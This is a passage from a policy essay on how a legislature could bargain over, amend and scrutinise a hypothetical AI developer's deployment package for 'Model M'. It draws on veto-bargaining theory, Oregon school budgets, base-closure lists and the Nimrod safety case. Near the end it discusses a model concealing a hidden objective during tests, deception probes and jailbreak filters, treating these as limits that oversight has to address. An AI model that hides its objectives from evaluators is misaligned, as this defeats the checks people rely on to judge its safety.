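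If the drafter is unsure what members want, members can reject terms they prefer to the fallback in the hope of better ones. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that this can end in two very different ways when both sides are patient.

In one case, the drafter begins with a demanding package and makes concessions quickly after each rejection. The median member ends up with a package close to her ideal, unless that ideal is extreme. Economists see the same pattern when sellers cannot commit to keeping a price high and patient buyers wait for the discount.

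The other pattern, which Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging, favours the drafter. Suppose the fallback is a ban and the median member's ideal is either 40 or 60. The drafter opens with strict terms, at about 20. If her ideal is 40, she accepts, because she expects the drafter to demand 100 next and would refuse that. If her ideal is 60, she rejects the opening offer as too strict. The drafter then knows that she is permissive and insists on 100. She accepts, since 100 is 40 points from her ideal and a ban is 60 points away. The drafter does better this way than with a single offer of 80 if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that her ideal is 60.

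The theory does not predict which pattern will occur, because Ali and colleagues conclude that it depends on norms, meaning what each side expects the other to do. Members would benefit from a norm that developers soften rejected packages. Under that norm, a drafter can do worse than if it had only one attempt. The results also apply to a committee, provided the drafter learns only whether its proposal passed. A legislature that publishes how each member voted gives the drafter more information for its next attempt.

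Rejecting one developer's package may also affect what other developers ask for. The median member in the earlier example, whose ideal is 40, finds terms of 80 exactly as bad as a ban, so she loses nothing by voting against them. If later drafters conclude from her vote that her ideal is probably 20, they will offer her 40, her actual ideal. Cameron (2000), in *Veto bargaining*, analyses how US presidents use threats and vetoes when their opponents control Congress.

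A legislature probably has a harder time building such a reputation than a president does, because a majority has to hold together and elections change its members. Some members will also have hospitals or companies in their districts that want the model now. A careful drafter can discourage rejection by asking for 70 instead of 80, so that the median member gives up 10 points if she votes no.

### Evidence from Oregon's school budgets

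School districts in Oregon needed voters' approval to spend more than an amount fixed by state law, so that amount was the fallback if voters said no. A district's spending in 1916 largely determined the fallback, and in many districts it was zero. Because later superintendents had no control over it, Romer and Rosenthal could compare districts with different fallbacks to find out whether a worse one led to larger budgets.

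*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that held budget elections for the 1971–72 school year. It estimated how proposals and votes varied with the fallback, after allowing for family income, the local tax burden and the number of children per family. The average first proposal was $957 per student.

The fallback mattered most when it was too low to keep the schools open. Ladha and colleagues estimated that threshold at about $211 per student, with a wide margin of error. Districts whose fallback was just below the threshold proposed budgets 14.3% larger than districts whose fallback was just above it. The threat of closure was real, since some districts' schools had shut for several months after voters rejected the budget.

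Above the threshold, the simple theory was less accurate. It predicts that proposals shrink as the fallback improves, but they grew slightly. Ladha and colleagues had allowed for either result because superintendents don't know who will turn out to vote. The Oregon figures are therefore better evidence about a disastrous fallback than about small differences between tolerable ones, and many members might find having no access to Model M only inconvenient.

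The districts could also try again after a defeat. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) had predicted that a superintendent with several attempts would start high and ask for less after each rejection. In practice, rejecting a budget won voters very little. Sixty-nine districts passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for more and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. The average proposal in those 42 districts fell from $985 to $973 per student.

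Ladha and colleagues suggest that superintendents expected more supporters to vote once closure seemed likely. They cite a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second attempt after more women with school-age children turned out. Most legislators already vote the first time, so a developer could not rely on higher turnout. But it could resubmit Model M unchanged and let the hospitals and security firms waiting for it pressure members.

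Voters also seem to have misunderstood the fallback. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, but the estimates suggest that voters acted as if almost none of this money existed. So they thought a no vote would leave schools much poorer than it really would. If they had known about the aid, nearly all districts would have been above the closure threshold.

Later research supports the main finding but not every detail. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986, found that large districts used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. It also found that those districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas Ladha and colleagues estimated that aid added to spending without reducing taxes.

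The strongest evidence comes from a change in Oregon law. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost a vote could still spend at least as much as the year before. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Because the fallback changed within one state under the same kind of vote, differences between districts are less likely to explain the result.

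Some officials did not push for the largest budget they could get. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) examined 544 districts in New York and found that large ones behaved as though they were maximising their budgets, while small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted. An AI developer might also ask for less than it could get, perhaps to keep its customers' trust. Members would be unwise to count on this, because the developer's own preferences, rather than their vote, would then be limiting what it asked for.

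### Bundling the provisions of Model M

Unlike a school budget, which is a single number, a deployment package contains many provisions that members may value differently. Suppose a legislature has three members. The first has software companies in her district that want to build on Model M, the second has hospitals in hers that want the cyber features, and the third wants security repairs to go ahead without a new vote each time. Each member gains 3 from her favoured provision and loses 1 from each of the other two. A provision that fails is worth 0 to everyone.

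| Provision | First member | Second member | Third member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Cyber features | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Right to update | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1–2 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes 3–0 |

Each provision would fail on its own, but the package passes unanimously because all three members are better off with it than with nothing. Bundling is therefore not necessarily a trick. If members could strike provisions one at a time, and each voted for her own immediate gain, they would remove all three and end up with no release. To do better under an open rule, they would have to promise to support one another's provisions. Romer and Rosenthal leave such deals out of their theory.

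But the drafter can use the support that the bundle creates to pass a provision that nobody in the legislature wants. It could extend the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 72 hours to 30 days, which would leave each member 0.5 worse off. Each member would still gain 0.5 from the package overall, and so would vote for it.

The drafter can go further because it needs only two votes. If it leaves out the right to update and the longer deadline, the first two members each gain 2 and the third loses 2. It can then add other terms that leave every member 1.5 worse off. The first two still gain 0.5 each, so they approve the package. The third loses 3.5, so the three members together are 2.5 worse off than with no release.

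A single scale from 0 to 100 hides these choices. One package may be strict about biology and loose about hacking, and another the reverse, and members may disagree about which is more permissive. Cameron and McCarty note that most predictions of the simpler theories still hold with several dimensions if each side acts as a single person. Unlike a president, a legislature often can't act that way. With several issues, there may be no median member whose approval decides the outcome, so the drafter can look for whichever majority requires the fewest concessions.

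### Hidden terms and rival models

Unlike Oregon's voters, who knew what budget they were voting on, members of a legislature cannot directly observe where Model M's package lies on the scale, because that depends on how well the safeguards work. If the filters fail more often than the developer claims in the safety case, a package that appears to be at 70 may actually be at 90. With a ban as the fallback, a median member with an ideal of 40 would accept 70 but refuse 90. The limit of 2m − q therefore applies only to what members believe they are approving. A broad right to update makes the problem worse, because the developer can also change the terms after the vote.

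Members may know just as little about the fallback. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extends the theory to cases where only the setter knows what will follow a failed proposal. The proposal may then give voters a clue about the fallback, and the setter writes it with that in mind. Model M's developer would know better than members whether it would keep supplying hospitals with its older model after a defeat. It would benefit if members expected a worse outcome than the true one, much as Oregon's superintendents benefited when voters overlooked state aid.

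Rival developers complicate the fallback further. Voters who reject a school budget stop the extra spending, but a legislature that rejects Model M may not stop a competitor from releasing a similar model outside its jurisdiction. Suppose members care only about the most permissive terms on which anyone offers a model this capable, and a foreign rival already offers one at 60. No voting procedure can bring those terms down to 40. Members lose nothing by approving Model M at anything up to 60, and they have good reason to refuse more.

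In that case the rival limits the drafter to 60, whereas a fully effective ban would have let it get 80. If the rival's terms are at 90, members can do little more than keep Model M's terms from being even looser. A competitor that members have already approved on moderate terms would help them more, because rejecting Model M would do less harm if hospitals had another model to use. Model M's developer would have an incentive to play down that alternative and to warn that a less careful rival was about to release its own model.

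## Why a legislature might give up the power to amend

Legislatures often impose yes-or-no votes on themselves, whereas state law imposed them on Oregon's voters. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observe in *Who Controls?* that legislatures around the world give policy work to experts and then accept the results "without question or amendment". Since the 1880s, a simple majority of the US House has been able to adopt a closed rule for a particular bill, so a majority that disliked the restriction could refuse it. Because a yes-or-no vote usually helps the drafter, members must expect something in return. Political scientists have mostly explained these rules as a way to get better information or to protect a bargain.

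### What a biased expert will reveal

Suppose Model M's developer knows how dangerous the model is on a scale from 0 to 100, but members of the legislature don't and consider every level equally likely. Members set the strictness of the safeguards on the same scale and want it to match the danger. The developer agrees that a more dangerous model needs stricter safeguards, but stricter safeguards drive away customers, so it always wants strictness set 10 points below the danger level.

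The developer can't credibly report an exact figure. If members took its word, a developer that knew the danger was 60 would report 50 and get the terms it wanted. Members who expected this would add 10 to every report, and the developer would then subtract another 10. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that an expert in this position in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

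With a gap of 10, the developer can credibly report whether the danger is between 0 and 70 or between 70 and 100. Members set strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 35 after a report of low danger and 85 after a report of high danger. The developer has no reason to lie about the range. If the danger is exactly 70, it wants strictness of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. If the danger is lower, it prefers 35, and if it is higher, it prefers 85.

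The lower range is more than twice as wide as the upper one, so members learn much less from a reassuring report than from an admission of high danger. As Crawford and Sobel show, an expert can reveal more when its preferences are closer to its audience's. The developer could distinguish three ranges if the gap were 5, but members would learn nothing from its report if the gap were 25 or more.

This theory assumes that nobody can check what the expert reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models of verifiable disclosure, in which experts can withhold information but can't lie. Those models fit test results that an outside assessor can repeat, and members can treat a missing test as a bad sign. But nobody can yet verify a developer's forecast of how much the model will improve over the next year through better prompting. Crawford and Sobel's result therefore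 applies best to the assumptions and statements of confidence in a safety case.

### What members gain by promising not to amend

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, used this theory to explain why members of the US House would restrict their own amendments. Their expert is a congressional committee that has to pay, in time and effort, to learn what a policy would do. The outcome x equals the policy p plus an unknown shock ω:

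x = p + ω

In the Model M example, ω is the danger, stricter safeguards make p more negative, and x is the remaining risk, measured from the level members accept. If ω is 60 and p is −60, x is 0. The chamber wants x to be 0, and the committee wants it to be a positive number, which is the gap between their ideals. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between x and its ideal.

The two sides then act in this order:

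1. The chamber commits itself to an open or a closed rule.
2. The committee decides whether to pay to learn ω. The chamber can see whether it did, but not what it learned.
3. The committee proposes a policy.
4. The chamber decides under the rule it chose.

Under the open rule, the chamber uses whatever it learns to bring the average outcome back to its own ideal. The committee gains from the reduced uncertainty, but it may decide that this gain isn't worth the effort of studying. Under the closed rule, the committee can also pull the outcome towards its own ideal. With a gap of 10, it would put in up to about two-thirds more effort to get the knowledge than it would under the open rule.

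The closed rule also makes proposals more informative. Suppose the fallback is strictness of 50, which members would choose if they knew nothing. If the danger is 90, a developer in the committee's position proposes its own ideal, 80. Members can then infer that the danger is 90. They accept because 80 is 10 points too loose, while the fallback is 40 points too loose. If the danger is between 20 and 60, the fallback suits members too well for this to work, and they learn only a range from the proposal. So members learn the exact danger in 60% of cases, but whenever they do, the terms are 10 points looser than they want.

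The table compares the rules using Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas. Each figure is the typical miss, the square root of the average squared distance between the outcome and the members' ideal.

| Gap between expert and members | Expert doesn't study | Expert studies, open rule | Expert studies, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.9 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 25.2 |
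| 22 | 28.9 | 26.3 | 32.4 |

When the gap is about 16 or less, members never do worse by giving up the power to amend. Between about 16 and 20, they gain only if the expert would not study without a promise of no amendments. Above 20, they should keep the power to amend. At a gap of 22, they do worse with an informed expert under a closed rule than with no information.

House members seem to follow roughly this advice. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) used House roll-call votes and found that bills from more biased sponsors were less likely to get a closed rule. A developer that earns money from a release is probably a very biased sponsor, though nobody can measure its gap on the scale above.

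The theory also fits a developer poorly because a developer has to study its model to build and sell it, whereas a committee may decide not to study a subject. A legislature might still want expensive tests that the developer would otherwise skip, such as a trial of whether untrained people can make a pathogen with the model's help, but it could require those tests by law without giving up the power to amend. Gilligan and Krehbiel also assume that the chamber can see whether the expert did the work. Members can see that a committee held hearings, but they would struggle to tell whether a developer's search for dangerous abilities was thorough or half-hearted.

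The figures in the table also depend on a fallback that suits members on average. If the fallback is a ban so strict that members would always prefer the developer's ideal terms, the developer proposes those terms and members accept. With a gap of 10, their typical miss is 10, smaller than under either rule in the table. With a gap of 30, it is 30, slightly worse than if they knew nothing. In this theory, combining a ban with a closed rule works for members only if the developer wants nearly the same terms as they do.

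### More than one expert

*Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan 2001) corrected the theory for legislatures with several experts. If the experts' biases point in opposite directions, members can get all the information under an open rule, or under one that restricts amendments only partly. A closed rule always leads to some inefficiency. If all the experts lean the same way, members can't get all the information under any rule, but they get more under a closed rule than under an open one. Krishna and Morgan find that this gain outweighs the harm from biased terms however biased the experts are, whereas Gilligan and Krehbiel would switch to an open rule once the experts' preferences are far enough from members'. They therefore disagree about the case closest to Model M, a single developer that wants much looser terms than members do.

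Experts with opposing interests help members because they are tempted to mislead them in opposite directions. Suppose a safety group also knew how dangerous Model M was and wanted safeguards 10 points stricter than members did. The developer would be tempted to understate the danger and the group to overstate it, so members would have good reason to believe a figure they both gave.

Model M's developer may not have such an opponent. Rival companies might want the release delayed, but they also want loose terms for their own models. A safety group has the opposite bias but knows little unless the developer gives it access to the model. A legislature would probably learn more by securing that access for critics or independent reviewers than by promising not to amend.

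Members could also change who questions the developer. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* analyses a legislature that relies on a lobbyist for information and appoints a committee to talk to the lobbyist and draft a bill. It shows that the best committee can be a biased one. This fits Crawford and Sobel's result, since a developer would tell more to people who largely agree with it. But those people would also write the bill, so members would have to weigh the extra candour against looser terms.

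*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2018) tested the two-expert theory in a laboratory. Participants played either a legislature or one of two committee members who had information about the right policy. The legislature decided under an open rule or a closed rule, which let it vote on only one member's proposal. The experiment also compared smaller biases with more extreme ones.

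Biased committee members still gave the legislature useful information, though less of it when their biases were more extreme. The open rule was better than the closed rule at keeping decisions from favouring the committee. When biases were smaller, this advantage outweighed the informational benefit that the closed rule has in theory.

That weakens the case against amendments, because in Gilligan and Krehbiel's original theory the argument for a closed rule is strongest when biases are small. The experiment is weaker evidence about a lone developer, since the legislature in it could compare what two people said.

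### Military base closure lists

Members may also give up the power to amend to protect a bargain that amendments would undo. Suppose three districts each have a military base that the country doesn't need. Closing a base saves every district 2 but costs the district that hosts it 5. If all three close, each district is better off by 1. But the first two members could vote to take their own bases off the list, so that their districts would each gain 2 and the third would lose 3. The third member could then offer the first a deal to spare their two bases and close the second's. Deals like these can undo any list, so members who fear being the one left out may agree to close nothing.

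In 1977 Congress passed a law requiring long assessments before any major closure, and for the next decade the Defense Department could not close a domestic base of significant size. Congress then set up a separate process and used it for five rounds of closures. Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, a report by Congress's own research staff, describes how a list came together in the later rounds:

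1. The defense secretary proposed closures, using published criteria. For the 2005 round, Congress wrote the criteria into law and put military value ahead of savings. Congress's auditors checked the department's data.
2. An independent commission from both parties held open hearings, visited bases and could add or remove closures. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent.
3. The president accepted the whole list or sent it back to the commission.
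4. The list took effect unless Congress enacted a joint resolution rejecting all of it within 45 days.

Members of Congress could not amend a resolution rejecting the list of base closures, and each chamber could debate it for at most two hours. Members would probably also have had to override a veto, because the president had just approved the list. *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) lists the votes.

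| Round | Votes for and against rejecting the list |
|---|---|
| 1988 | House, 43–381 |
| 1991 | House, 60–364. The Senate postponed its own resolution indefinitely. |
| 1993 | Senate, 12–83 |
| 1995 | House, 75–343 |
| 2005 | House, 85–324 |

All five lists took effect. The lopsided votes are poor evidence that members thought the lists were good, because members whose districts were spared had little reason to reopen the question, and those whose districts lost bases could safely vote no in protest. The change in what Congress could get done is better evidence. *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood 2002) reports that the first four commissions recommended closing or realigning 97 major bases and that the government did so on schedule. The Defense Department estimated net savings of about $15.5 billion.

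Congress found those savings harder to check. Its auditors repeatedly found the department's estimates unreliable, and the 2005 commission called the original estimate for its own round "vastly overestimated". The auditors also complained that the department had bundled several closures together, which made it hard to see what each would cost or save. A developer could similarly hide a weak provision of Model M's package by bundling it with others.

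The process depended on a promise that Congress could have broken. Either chamber can set aside rules such as the ban on amendments at any time, even when they are in a statute. The House set aside some of the rules in 1989 and 2005, and the Senate did so in 1993, but they changed only the timetable, the length of debate and who could call up the resolution, and kept the ban on amendments. A developer that had revealed more in return for such a ban would have to trust the legislature to show similar restraint.

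A package for Model M could unravel the way a closure list can. Safeguards impose local burdens, so one member might ask to exempt a hospital in her district from vetting, another a software company, and so on until the vetting protected nobody. A closed rule would prevent that. But Congress gave up the power to amend a list that an independent commission had revised after public hearings. The developer is more like the Defense Department, which proposed the closures but could not put its own list to the vote. The developer also has a commercial stake in approval, and if it alone decided who would gain from the package, there may be no balanced bargain to protect.

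### The French package vote

France's 1958 constitution gives the government two ways to stop deputies from rewriting its bills. In a package vote, deputies vote once on a text that includes only the amendments the government accepts. Under the "guillotine", a bill passes without a vote unless deputies bring down the government. *Rationalizing Parliament*, by the political scientist John Huber, notes that critics often denounce both as antidemocratic. Huber writes that the constitution's drafters defended them as a way to stabilise governments by securing executive control over policy.

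Huber (1992), in *Restrictive Legislative Procedures in France and the United States*, found that French governments used the procedures on the same types of bills that often get closed rules in Congress: those that distribute benefits among groups and those that fall within several committees' responsibilities. This pattern suggests that governments don't use the procedures only against the opposition. Huber argues that they can also help parties within the governing majority bargain with each other.

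Suppose two parties govern together. One accepts a tax cut it dislikes in return for housing money that its partner dislikes. If deputies can amend the bill, the first party can vote with the opposition to remove the tax cut and keep the housing money. Its partner knows this and may refuse the deal. A package vote makes the deal safer because both parts pass or fail together.

Amendments can also protect a coalition's deal. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, point out that a coalition relies on individual ministers to draft bills, and they may do so to suit their own party. Legislative review lets the other parties correct such bills. A closed rule therefore helps a coalition only if the text matches what the parties agreed.

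Model M's developer is not part of any coalition, so defeating its package would not break an agreement between governing parties. The developer also risks less than a government does. As Huber (1996) explains in *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, a prime minister can tie a policy to the government's survival. A prime minister who loses such a vote may lose office, while a developer can revise its package and try again. The coalition argument would apply if governing parties had agreed on the terms of release and the government then submitted them as its own proposal. Voters could then also hold the government responsible for the terms.

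### Amendments that undermine the safety case

A better reason to restrict amendments to a deployment package is that a safety case covers a model in a stated setting, and an amendment can change that setting without anyone testing the result. Suppose a member proposes during the debate that every small clinic should get the version of Model M that performs hacking tasks. The developer designed its vetting for banks, security firms and hospitals, so its evidence that vetting keeps attackers out may not hold for thousands of clinics.

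Stricter terms can also undermine the safety case. An amendment to protect privacy might forbid the developer to scan users' conversations, which would remove the monitoring that the control argument relies on. Members could vote for either change in good faith and approve a package that nobody had argued was safe.

This justifies checking amendments before the final vote, but not banning them. Many changes would leave the evidence intact. Members could shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 24, or restrict the right to update to minor repairs, without adding a user or removing a safeguard. The US House already has a procedure between these extremes, called a structured rule, which allows only amendments listed in advance. Structured and closed rules have become the House's main way of handling important bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House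 Legislative Procedures and House Committee Organization*.

If a legislature used a structured rule for Model M, someone would have to decide which amendments were technically sound enough to list. The developer knows the system best, but it would be tempted to call any amendment it disliked unsafe. People who can judge the safety case and have no stake in the release should make the decision.

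## What a legislative committee can test in a safety case

Most members of a legislature could not judge for themselves whether Model M's safeguards work, or whether an amendment would weaken them. They would probably leave that to a committee, which could question the developer, hear from other experts and report to the chamber before the vote. The committee can check much of what the developer says about the model, but those checks cannot establish whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

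### Facts and acceptable risk

Suppose all the committee's members accept two estimates: Model M has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and its security work for hospitals will save two lives a year. On average, the model would cause 0.1 deaths a year and prevent two. One member votes yes because of those figures, while another votes no because most of the people who might die would get nothing from the model and never agreed to the risk. More testing can't settle their disagreement, because they already accept the same estimates.

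Residual risk is the danger that remains after all safeguards are in place. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users, developers and others affected need to decide how much of it they will tolerate. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. Someone still has to decide what counts as grossly more. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe can make the harm look infinite, in which case no safeguard would cost too much. They offer the British principle as a solution, but it helps only if someone first decides how much weight to give such a loss.

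AI developers rarely define how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors', so if one company relaxed its standards, the others could follow.

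The scores are partly subjective and cover what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a developer that states no limit still has one in practice, because it has to decide when its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can't easily dispute an unstated limit or notice when the developer changes it.

A legislature could set the limit itself before any package arrives. Stelling and colleagues describe how to make such a limit testable by pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For Model M, the rule might be that if the model helps untrained people complete more than a fifth of the laboratory steps for making a pathogen, the filters must stop at least 99.9% of skilled attempts to get that help. Experts can check both numbers and debate whether the pair keeps the risk below the limit, which is a hard factual question, but elected members should choose how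 low to set the limit.

Political choices also affect which harms the developer counts. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues point out that definitions like this leave out the psychological harm that a flattering model might do to its users, and ask who should decide what to include. If Model M's developer decided which harms to include, the committee should tell the chamber.

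### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (reprinted in Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

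In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper safeguards, including the fatal one. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

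The Nimrod safety case failed even though it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A developer could make the same mistake with Model M if its staff had used the model for months without an accident.

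Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were far too long and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether the drafters had followed the right process, not whether the argument was sound. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard the same complaint about auditors. A committee should therefore draw little reassurance from the length of Model M's safety case, or from an audit that only confirms the developer followed its own procedures.

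Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be shorter and to be written with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming the equipment was safe.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is partly to blame. People who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read ambiguous evidence in their favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson (2014) argued in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, that a required process avoids this problem because the developer has to follow it and doesn't choose which information to give the regulator.

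The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) replied in the same discussion by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, designated engineering representatives don't suffer from it badly. These engineers approve aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf, and many of them work for the manufacturer. His example may not carry over to AI, because aviation engineers check designs against detailed standards that AI developers don't yet have.

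Other defenders of safety cases concede more. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, though they reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson identifies resemble Haddon-Cave's findings.

AI researchers have had a similar argument. Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers reason, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case makes developers collect evidence about risks throughout a project. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions during design, not merely because the engines passed tests.

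Leveson's remedy would be hard to apply on its own to Model M, because there is no agreed list of tests that covers a frontier model's dangers. A legislature could still require some tests of every developer, publish the results whether or not they support the developer's argument, and have someone else look for what the developer missed.

### Questions for Model M's developer

The committee could review Model M's package in the order below. The answers in the last column sound reassuring but leave the question open.

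| Step | Question | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which versions, users and tools does the safety case cover? | "It covers all use permitted by our policies." |
| Assumptions | How much does the risk rise if you take a month to block a new jailbreak? | "We are confident that we would block it within two days." |
| Missing hazards | Who looked for dangers outside biology and hacking, and what did they find? | "We assessed every category in our safety framework." |
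| Quality of evidence | How many times did skilled testers try to get past the biological filters, and how often did they succeed? | "The filters performed strongly in extensive testing." |
| Defeating the claim | What result would make you withdraw the claim that vetting keeps attackers out? | "We have seen no evidence that vetting fails." |
| Redactions | Who outside the company has read the redacted passages? | "We removed only sensitive material." |
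| Tested and released systems | Did you test the same model, filters and tools that customers will get? | "We tested a near-final version." |

Scope comes first because nobody can list a system's hazards without knowing what the system includes and where people will use it. The committee needs a fixed list of these to compare with the package, and the developer's policies are a poor guide because the company can rewrite them after the vote. If the hacking version can run programs on a hospital's network but the safety case covers only written answers, the developer is seeking approval for more than its safety case covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, warns against judging a whole system by one of its components.

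When a committee tests an assumption, the developer's confidence in it matters less than how much the safety case depends on it. For example, the safety case for Model M may assume that the developer will block jailbreaks quickly. If the model would still be acceptably safe with a jailbreak left open for two months, the committee can move on. If the risk would become unacceptable after a week, members should ask how long the developer took to block the last ten jailbreaks.

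Hazards missing from the safety case are harder to find, because members have nothing to read about them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The Nimrod's crews and engineers might have pointed out dangers that its safety case missed, so the committee should hear from people who will work with Model M. A hospital's security staff might explain that dozens of employees share one login. Anyone who stole it would get the hacking version without being vetted by the developer.

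A committee can also check whether a developer ran enough tests to support its claimed failure rate. Suppose testers send the biological filters 300 dangerous requests and the filters block every one. If the true failure rate were 1%, the filters would still block all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. So the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 1%, which would let through nearly 100 of every 10,000 such requests. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million attempts without a failure. These calculations hold only if attackers send the same kinds of requests as testers, but attackers will look for kinds the testers never tried.

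A developer that can't name any result that would defeat its claim has given the committee nothing to test. The developer of Model M, for example, might agree to withdraw its claim about vetting if testers posing as a security firm obtained the hacking version even once. The committee should get that commitment before the test, because a developer will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. The safety researcher Tim Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, calls the outcome an "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that the system doesn't quite work as intended but argue that this is fine. The committee should also check the commitment's wording, because most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

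Some redactions are sensible, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. The committee can still insist on an index that gives the subject of each redacted passage, the reason for removing it and the claims that depend on it. Members should treat a claim as unsupported if it depends on evidence that no independent person has read.

The final step is to compare the system the developer tested with the one it wants to release. More training, a new tool or a cheaper filter could change the results. The committee should ask for a list of every difference and have someone repeat the most important tests on the final version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. An approval therefore also needs terms for later changes to the system.

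### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

Some claims would remain doubtful even if the developer answered every question well. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes between showing that a model has a property and showing that it lacks one. Testers can show that Model M can write an attack program by getting it to write one. They can't show in the same way that it has no hidden objective, because a model that concealed its objective during tests would produce the same answers as a model that had none.

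Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. They argue that many of these rely on behavioural tests for claims that such tests can't support. They call a claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the conclusion, though a fragile claim may still be true. For narrower matters, such as bias or a specific ability, they think behavioural tests are often adequate.

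A safety case could also include evidence from inside the model, such as results from a probe, a simple statistical tool that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether, for example, it is being deceptive. In one study, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But suppose only one in 1,000 of Model M's responses is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, a probe with those rates would correctly flag at least 95 and wrongly flag 999, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. The probe could help investigators decide where to look, but it would not prove that the model was honest.

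Defenders of current methods argue that a safety case based on good behavioural tests can give probabilities reliable enough to act on, as such tests do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what the products can do. They consider the strongest objection to their own proposal to be that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence, since a probe might respond to something that merely accompanies deception. They would rely on internal evidence only where several methods agreed, and they want developers to try it voluntarily before any law requires it. They say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives through behavioural tests alone.

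The problem is limited for Model M because its safety case relies mostly on controls that testers can attack directly, such as a filter or a vetting system. The committee should look for places where the argument depends on the model's good intentions. For instance, if Model M helps to monitor its own users, the developer is assuming that it would report abuse honestly, which ordinary tests can't establish.

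### Where a committee can get advice

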